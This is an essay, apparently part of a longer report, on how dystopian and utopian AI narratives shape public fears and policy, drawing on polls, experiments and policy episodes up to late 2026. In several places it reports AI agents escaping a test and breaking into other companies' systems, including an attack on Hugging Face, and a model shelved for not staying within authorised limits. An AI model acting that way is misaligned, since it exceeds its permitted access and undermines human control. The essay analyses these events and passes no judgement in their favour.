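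Someone can accept the conclusion about defined tasks without accepting the argument from the history of eugenics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues on scientific grounds that researchers should state specific goals, pursue several approaches at once and involve more disciplines and communities. These grounds are a firmer basis for the recommendation because they don't depend on Huxley's membership of the Eugenics Society.

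### If AI is advancing fast

Rapid progress weakens the claim that only faith could lead someone to expect AGI. Torres recalls that longtermists once struggled to interest Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in superintelligence. Gebru, who knew Bengio, was dismayed when he began to warn of extinction. She took it as a sign of a secular religion, and wondered whether scientists adopt it because they want to feel important. Hinton and Bengio have given a simpler explanation for changing their minds, which is that language models improved much faster than they had expected. Their change of mind is evidence about AI's progress, but not about the rest of the transhumanist vision. AI's better results in mathematics do not make it more likely that Kurzweil will bring back his father, or show that posthumans ought to fill the galaxy.

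The worry about concentrated power becomes stronger if AI systems could do most of the jobs of workers and officials. Workers can now resist an employer by striking or resigning, and officials can refuse a ruler's orders. A few companies or governments that controlled such AI systems would need much less cooperation from everyone else. This danger is greatest if the AI works as its owners intend, so solving alignment would not remove it.

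As general models improve, building only systems for defined tasks also means giving up more. AlphaFold shows how much a narrow system can achieve in biology, but the best results on FrontierMath came from GPT-6 Astra, a general model. Anyone who wants to give up general models now has to accept losing such results or show that narrower systems could produce them. But more capable agents can also do more damage when they ignore their instructions, which strengthens the case for limiting their tasks and their access to other computers.

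Torres's position overlaps with Yudkowsky's here. Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky still hopes for a posthuman future once people know how to reach it safely, but Torres does not want that future at all. A government could stop the development of superintelligence for the next twenty years without deciding which of them is right about what should happen afterwards.

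## What stories about AI do to public fears

Many critics of the dystopian framing think it makes the public afraid of the wrong things. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the distraction argument and finds versions of it in Gebru and Thorstad. As a claim about the public, it has three parts:

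1. Fiction and news about AI emphasise catastrophe.
2. People who see these stories become more afraid of catastrophe.
3. That fear makes them less concerned about present harms.

The argument that stories about dangerous AI distract the public from nearer problems depends on people seeing the stories, fearing extinction more as a result, and then worrying less about problems such as losing their jobs. But people can watch a film about murderous robots without changing their minds, and they can come to fear extinction without worrying any less about their jobs.

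### Catastrophe in fiction and news

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in a 1921 play about artificial workers who rise up against their masters. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) follows this plot through *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In each, a machine becomes conscious, escapes the purpose its makers gave it and turns on them. Other fictional machines are friendly, such as Wall-E and Data in *Star Trek*, and some recent films are harder to classify. In *Her* (2013), the AI harms nobody but outgrows the lonely man who loves it, and leaves him.

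Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about intelligent machines and, in a 2019 article, sorted the contents into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| **Immortality:** people live much longer | **Inhumanity:** they lose their identity |
| **Ease:** nobody has to work | **Obsolescence:** nobody needs their work |
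| **Gratification:** AI fulfils people's desires | **Alienation:** people stop needing one another |
| **Dominance:** AI gives its owners power over others | **Uprising:** AI turns against them |

Only the last of these fears is about machines revolting, and obsolescence is close to the present worry about jobs. But the scheme does not show how often each theme appears. A 2018 report on AI narratives from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded that popular portrayals tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes and rely too much on humanlike robots. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar complaint. One said that the disasters in books by Bostrom and others are easy to talk about because the stories are vivid, which doesn't make them the greatest risk.

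The evidence about news is more mixed. A 2018 study by the Reuters Institute in Oxford found that nearly 60% of British articles about AI were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of *New York Times* coverage up to 2016 and found it consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI had grown. Both studies predate ChatGPT. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite a study of British headlines from 2023 as evidence that alarmist coverage often discusses existential risk. So the first part of the critics' claim is fairly accurate about films, but less so about news.

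Frightening fiction could also make people less afraid. Goode notes that journalists mention Skynet, the murderous AI in *The Terminator*, both to dramatise a danger and to mock people who believe in one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suspect that Hollywood leads audiences to think of an AI takeover as something for superhero villains. Goode still defends "evocative stories", because few people start thinking about a technical subject without one.

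### What people say they fear

In June 2026, 52% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that almost all of the rise in concern happened in a single year, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The figure has since stayed between 50% and 52%. Those small changes may be noise, since the latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

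Fear for jobs has kept growing. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026).

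The level of concern about catastrophe depends heavily on the question asked. The highest figure in the table comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the lowest two come from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The others come from a Politico poll described in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) and from Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*.

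| Source, with month in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Quinnipiac University Poll, September** | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| **Politico, in The Blaze, September** | See at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| **Fox News, February–March** | Extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% |
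| **Jain, May–June** | Think it likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% |
| **Jain, May–June** | Rank AI among their two most important issues | 6% |

Some of the differences may reflect the dates, because both September polls followed the summer's hacking incidents. "Concerned" is also ambiguous. A comment in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* notes that people asked how concerned they are may or may not consider how likely they think the outcome is. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could reasonably answer "very concerned" to Quinnipiac and "not likely" to Jain.

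Comparing answers within one poll is safer than comparing across polls. In the Fox News survey, 80% were extremely or very concerned that AI is eroding trust in what people see and hear in the news and on social media, while 52% were as concerned about AI taking control. YouGov asked about technology in general and found that 84% worried about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but only 41% worried that a technology would end the human race. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Extinction is therefore a common fear in the United States, but not the main one.

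### Why exposure is hard to connect to fear

Suppose a survey found that people who read a lot about AI were more worried about it. That would not show that reading caused the worry. Imagine 100 anxious people, of whom 80% fear AI, and 100 calm people, of whom 20% do. Three-quarters of the anxious people read news about AI, but only a quarter of the calm ones. If reading changes nobody's mind, the result is still:

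| | Anxious | Calm | Share who fear AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Readers** | 75 | 25 | 65% |
| **Non-readers** | 25 | 75 | 35% |

The opposite mistake is also possible, because science fiction fans may like technology more than other people do. Films could frighten them a little and still leave them less afraid than other people.

Trends over time have the same weakness. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, shortly before that year's Pew survey, and over the following months newspapers published both enthusiasm and warnings. The jump in concern could have come from the warnings, the product itself or fear of losing work. Similarly, people who became more worried in September 2026 had read alarming news about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, but the break-ins had actually happened.

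Political differences are some evidence against films explaining much of the public's fear of AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest survey, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals and conservatives have grown up with much the same films, but they follow different news and different politicians. The pattern may not last, though. In the Fox News survey early in 2026, very conservative voters were among the most worried about AI taking control.

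*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), co-authored by Nate Soares, comes closer to measuring the effect of a warning. It surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk on the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Afterwards the 89 attendees put the risk at a median of 70%, compared with the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The result is weak evidence about the general public, because people who attend such a talk are unusually interested in the subject. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

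### Does fear of catastrophe displace other fears?

Random assignment keeps readers' existing anxiety from influencing which stories they see. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each person took part in only one experiment, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

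Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be the same across topics.

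Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely it was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. They used all three measures in the third experiment.

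The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with the control group. P is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would be expected to pass by chance even if none were true, and the adjusted P accounts for this.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
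|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability to cause existential risks** | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| **Capability to cause immediate risks** | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| **Likelihood of immediate risks** | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
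| **Impact of immediate risks** | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Catastrophe headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously, which supports the second part of the critics' claim. The effect was modest, a rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range.

The third part had much less support. If fear of extinction displaced other fears, the ratings of immediate risks should have fallen, but most of them rose slightly. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second experiment, which only just missed the adjusted threshold and did not recur in the third experiment. The drop may have been due to chance or to the British participants, since the third experiment had none.

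These results make a large displacement unlikely, but they do not rule out a small one. The third experiment's figures for impact are compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points, a rise of about 0.4, or anything in between. The article's title therefore slightly overstates the finding. Hoes puts it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

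In the third experiment, participants also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and rated the two as roughly equal in impact. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people worry more about immediate harms. That is probably true, given the polls, but the likelihood ratings are weak evidence for it. AI already produces misinformation, so even someone terrified of extinction should rate misinformation as more likely.

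The main limitation is that participants saw only five headlines and gave their ratings in the same survey, which is very different from a lifetime of films or three years of warnings from famous scientists. The article also reports people's opinions rather than how they use their time or money. A reader can worry about extinction and misinformation at once, but a donor with $100 has to divide it between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions are distracted, for example in allocating funding and regulatory attention.

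Other evidence suggests that fears about AI tend to go together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about other aspects of it. In 2025 YouGov found that concern about human extinction had risen since March while the share of Americans expecting AI to cut jobs in their own industry had fallen, which looks more like one fear displacing another. But slightly more people were also very concerned about particular effects of AI, so people were not simply exchanging one fear for another. Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has said publicly that he was wrong.

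Stories can widen the range of harms people think about. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared people who read a story, people who also discussed it interactively, and a control group. Nearly 80% of the harms the control group named were damage to health, loss of a service or violations of privacy. Some harms, including political and cultural ones, came up only among people who had discussed a story.

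The researchers measured this variety by entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories. Entropy was 2.3 in the control group, 2.9 with a story, and 3.7 with a story and discussion, equivalent to an even spread over about five, eight and thirteen of the seventeen possible categories. The discussion seems to have had a larger effect than the story, and these stories were about hospitals, not extinction. Still, the experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that vivid speculation necessarily narrows people's attention.

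### Which warnings make people act

Campaigners worry instead that extinction stories don't work. Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, but they advise campaigners to talk about something else. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

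Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message came up about three times per person. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could rate every message as important.

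Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons:

- People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and become defensive when someone reminds them.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid intelligence explosion seems unrealistic.
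- They engage more with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

These explanations are plausible, but the message test doesn't show which, if any, is right. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. Other research gives some support to the personal relevance explanation. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which writing stories with an AI about how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives made the risk feel closer to people. But it warns that a personal story can also distract from the political problem behind it.

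Three messages per theme are a small sample of what a campaigner might say. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The theme's other messages averaged zero, meaning people picked them as most and least persuasive about equally often. Better messages about extinction might also score higher.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that people will act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. And because the test only compares messages, a message that ranks last may still have an effect. Nearly everyone might pick a warning about jobs as stronger than one about extinction, even if the first would persuade 30 people in a hundred to sign a petition and the second would persuade 25.

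These results do not contradict those of Hoes and Gilardi, who measured whether headlines change people's estimates of a danger, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues asked which danger would get people to act. A man who reads about extinction might raise his estimate of the risk slightly, remain just as worried about deepfakes, and sign only the petition about his job. Jain's poll suggests that many people are like him. A quarter of voters thought extinction by AI likely but left AI off their list of the two most important issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Some of them may think that no government could prevent extinction, or that it is too far off to affect how they vote.

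The message test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that loss of control was too abstract to move people because nothing like it had ever happened, whereas news of a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot had led to a surge in searches about AI regulation. Campaigners can now point to real agents that broke out of a test. By September 2026, 48% of Americans in the Politico poll favoured pausing AI development, and 31% wanted it to continue. This doesn't show that extinction has become the more persuasive theme, because people can want a pause to protect their jobs. Repeating the message test with a message about the escaped agents would be a better way to find out.

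## What these narratives do to policy

Few voters count extinction by AI among their most important issues, but a warning can still change policy if it convinces ministers or the people who draft laws. Critics say that warnings about AI distract lawmakers from present harms, that they help the companies that issue them, and that they reached governments because rich donors paid for access. But governments also respond to incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, and to groups that stand to gain or lose.

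### Shared pictures of the future

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, uses the term *sociotechnical imaginaries* for pictures of the future that steer institutions. She defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to make possible. In 2009 she and Sang-Hyun Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials saw nuclear energy as a danger that a responsible government had to contain, while South Korean officials saw it as a way to develop the country.

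Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), apply the idea to AI by comparing three manifestos: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement of why superintelligence is dangerous, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute. For each, they ask what future it describes, whose values it favours, what role it gives to science, and how much people can still change. They conclude that all three are deterministic, because each presents one future as nearly certain unless people adopt its remedy. The remedies are, respectively, a global off switch, free markets, and control by communities.

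This is a loose use of "deterministic". A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist, and the institute's warning is conditional in the same way. The institute may exaggerate the danger, but it says that people can avert it. The choice of texts also helps to explain the result, since people usually write manifestos to argue that the outcome depends on following their advice.

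Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in government policy. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk classes in advance, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for its rules on large models, and a 2025 order by President Trump treats AI as a race. But Oldenburg and Papyshev say they cannot explain how these assumptions reach policymakers. Officials may have absorbed the manifestos, or they may have needed rules that companies could apply before anyone got hurt.

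Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) use a related method called vision assessment, which examines the assumptions that make a predicted future seem plausible. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases and found 233 entries on existential risk from AI. They removed duplicates and unsuitable papers, which left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans, assumed that it would become conscious, or calculated when a catastrophe would happen and how likely it was. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not give these risks priority.

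The gap they found is real, although newer papers on the intelligence explosion do discuss chip shortages. But weak arguments in 81 papers do not show that the conclusion is false. The sample leaves out influential books such as Bostrom's, and because it contains no laws, it cannot show how the papers affected policy. For that, Bareis and colleagues rely on examples, and one of them is backwards. They say the ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen's manifesto attacks the idea of existential risk, and Vance dismissed worries about AI safety in a speech in Paris in February 2025.

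Neither study shows that stories cause policies. If a story caused a policy, we would expect officials to change course when they adopted the story, even if nothing else had happened. If an incident caused it, the policy should come soon afterwards and deal with what went wrong. If an interest group caused it, the group should have lobbied for it, and the details should favour the group. Several causes can work together, so the most useful cases to study are those in which each cause would lead to a different policy.

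### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

The June 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* compares talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that hides the harm AI is already doing. It also argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

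*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) replies that the editors failed to consider the consequences of being wrong about extinction. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argues that people can take both kinds of risk seriously. Even if all of these arguments are correct, lawmakers might still have neglected present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about catastrophe hardly changes how people rate immediate risks, but a legislature has limited time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico he worried that Congress would give AI only "one shot" before moving on (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023).

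The laws passed since then show little crowding out. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the extinction warnings became prominent, and most of its rules concern present uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers later added duties for the most powerful general models to address dangers such as loss of control, but kept the earlier rules. Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes.

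Groups that work on present harms also kept raising money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its 2021 grant. The foundation's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023 than in the months before it. Interest in present harms therefore did not collapse, although grants and searches might have grown even more without the warnings.

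The strongest evidence of crowding out comes from Britain. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with the other harms. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It mostly cited crime, weapons and cyberattacks as reasons, so fear of extinction only partly explains the change.

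Researchers could test the charge more directly by following bills about present harms through a legislature. If some failed because staff or committee time went to bills about catastrophe, *Nature*'s case would be much stronger.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that AI companies use pseudoscientific reports and talk of existential risk to direct regulators towards imaginary dangers. Other critics add that talk of existential risk is good advertising because it makes the technology sound very powerful. Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competition.

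The dispute over regulatory capture began in 2023, when Altman urged Congress to require licences for companies that develop advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with such a system, so licensing would entrench them further. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on catastrophic risks, replied that the rules would burden only the richest companies, because smaller ones build less dangerous systems.

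Either could be right, depending on where the rule starts to apply. Suppose complying costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half for one that earns $20 million. If the rule covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the small company pays nothing until it tries to build such a model. A high threshold therefore protects most small companies, but it could still discourage the few that might have become serious rivals.

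Vinge and Joy gave the warning long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it did not begin as advertising. Companies can still exploit it.

The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A company that talked about danger only to impress customers would have little reason to hold back a product. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, so it also had to worry about lawsuits and investigations. A costly pause with no scandal before it would be much better evidence.

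Companies have also opposed rules that the warnings seemed to support. Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety testing for the largest models. These cases count against the claim that companies spread fear to get strict rules. They fit a different suspicion, that companies prefer to be seen worrying about distant dangers while resisting any law with penalties.

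### Did donors buy influence?

Open Philanthropy, which is close to the effective altruism movement, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported that in 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, who worked in congressional offices, government departments and think tanks. Three senators who were leading the work on AI laws each had a fellow, though one of the three fellows worked mainly on biosecurity.

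Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Moskovitz, also had ties to the companies that Congress was proposing to regulate. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 for work on AI safety. Critics called this a conflict of interest. Moskovitz replied that he would give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work.

Lazzaro (2023), writing in *Fortune*, described the influence as covert. This is fair in one case. A researcher at RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, said he had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. But Horizon published its fellows' biographies on its website and said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or send fellows to particular offices. A 2022 Open Philanthropy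 document had said that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity.

Outside money for congressional staff was not unusual either. Google and Microsoft were helping to pay AI staffers in Congress through a science nonprofit, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023).

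Access does not guarantee influence. The clearest sign of influence is a remark that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, made at an internal meeting in October 2023. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he said RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" that he expected the following week. Biden issued his order on AI at the end of that month. But Matheny had a reason to exaggerate RAND's importance when speaking to his own staff, the order also covered the present harms that critics feared it would neglect, and Congress did not adopt the licensing plan.

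The opponents of strict rules soon had more to spend. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen's investment firm and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. The lobbyists may have influenced him, or he may have become less worried after a year without a disaster. If he returned to his earlier view after the incidents of 2026, the second explanation would be more likely.

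By 2026 the industry was spending directly on elections. *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations*, a Politico profile from July 2026, reports that Leading the Future started with more than $100 million and aims to defeat candidates who support the strictest rules. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among Leading the Future's backers. If OpenAI's warnings were a plan to get strict rules, Brockman would be funding opposition to that plan. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* describes another campaign, by the Innovation Council, to support candidates loyal to Trump's AI agenda.

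The Open Philanthropy grants that Politico listed in 2023, to Horizon, RAND, the Center for AI Safety and a Georgetown University technology centre, total about $120 million. Two industry campaigns have since each raised or promised a similar sum. The grants were spread over about four years and partly funded research on other subjects, whereas the industry campaigns concentrate on politics. So if money decides AI policy, recent spending has favoured looser rules. But political groups often back candidates who would have won anyway, so researchers would have to compare similar contests with and without the money to measure its effect.

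### From the extinction statement to Paris

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio signed it. Government leaders soon used similar language. The table gives the most likely main cause of each of seven later episodes, and evidence that could show that judgement to be wrong.

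| Episode | Likeliest main cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Von der Leyen's speech, 2023** | Story | Drafts of the speech, and records of who advised her |
| **Veto of SB 1047, 2024** | Interest | Whether the governor objected before companies lobbied him |
| **Vance in Paris, 2025** | Story and interest | Whether the policy survives a change of donors or a serious accident |
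| **Amodei's call to slow down, 2026** | Incident | Whether Anthropic still wants limits when it is behind its rivals |
| **US–China dialogue, 2026** | Incident | Whether officials had planned the talks before July |
| **White House Accord, 2026** | Incident, on terms that suit companies | Whether a bad audit costs a company anything |
| **Trump's refusal to "stifle" AI, 2026** | Interest | Whether he would accept limits that China also accepted |

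Bareis and colleagues point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. No AI system had come close to threatening humanity, so she could not have been responding to such an incident. The warning had less effect on the law than it might seem, because committees of the Parliament had already voted for duties on general models on 11 May, more than two weeks before the statement came out. Negotiators agreed on stricter duties for the most powerful models in December. The warning could have influenced those, but by then ChatGPT had also given negotiators a reason to act.

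The story had more influence on the text of SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, and Bareis and colleagues quote a description of the models the bill covered as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". California's legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

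Newsom's objection was reasonable, but he made it after heavy lobbying by companies in his state. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which suggests he objected more to the first bill's burden than to its subject. In the month before the veto, he had signed seventeen bills on deepfakes and other generative AI issues, so California acted on present harms despite the argument over catastrophe.

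At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also warned officials to ask whether safety rules requested by a large company would benefit the public or the company. He was using left-wing critics' argument about regulatory capture to oppose regulation that many of them want.

No new evidence since Biden's order had shown that AI was safer, but the United States had a new government with a different story about AI and different supporters, including investors such as Andreessen. Because the story and the supporters changed together, one cannot tell from the speech which mattered more. DeepSeek's release of a strong Chinese model a few weeks earlier may also have strengthened the case for developing AI quickly.

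### Policy after the incidents of 2026

The summer's break-ins by AI agents make it easier to separate the causes, because they changed the facts while the same people stayed in office. Amodei had warned about superhuman AI for years, but he first called for a slower pace in September, after agents from his company and others had attacked outsiders. The timing suggests the incidents changed his mind about policy. His company could also gain from a slowdown that kept its rivals from advancing, but that was already true before the summer.

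Later that month the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, the American side used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's statement called the talks an AI dialogue. The two governments have different pictures of the future, but they may have agreed on this practical measure because an incident had alarmed them both. Their common interest in keeping the technology out of criminal hands, which does not depend on the summer's events, could also explain the agreement.

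On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to supervise the teams that run the controls. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but no law enforces it. He does not share the fear that AI could destroy humanity, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

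Trump rejects the dystopian story, so it is unlikely to explain why he signed. The incidents are a better explanation. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Unexpected access of this kind is a fair description of what the agents did in July. The lack of penalties is better explained by the interests of the companies, which helped to agree the terms, and of a president who wants them to move fast.

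Trump's order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" shows how little a change of language can do by itself. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that the Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains aircraft and weapons, now has a "Data and Super Intelligence Strategy". Under it, staff are to list their databases, store data in standard formats and take training courses. The implementation plan is dated 1 September, four weeks before the order, so the new term probably changed little except the title. One official said that "you literally cannot have SI without good data", but ordinary software also needs good data.

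The new bodies set up since October mostly pursue older aims. Trump gave his Super Intelligence Force the task of keeping the country ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the head of American intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate action against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, and advise on laws that avoid "burdensome regulation" (National Law Review, 2026, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). Those aims do not include stopping a company's own agents from escaping, although that was the summer's most alarming event. National rivalry and a dislike of regulation explain this task force better than the incidents do.

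The midterm elections may bring more pressure on the companies. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate their dealings with Trump. If Democrats also write binding rules, the content will help show what they were responding to. Rules on access to outside computers would suggest they were responding to the incidents, and rules on jobs would suggest they were responding to voters' main worry.

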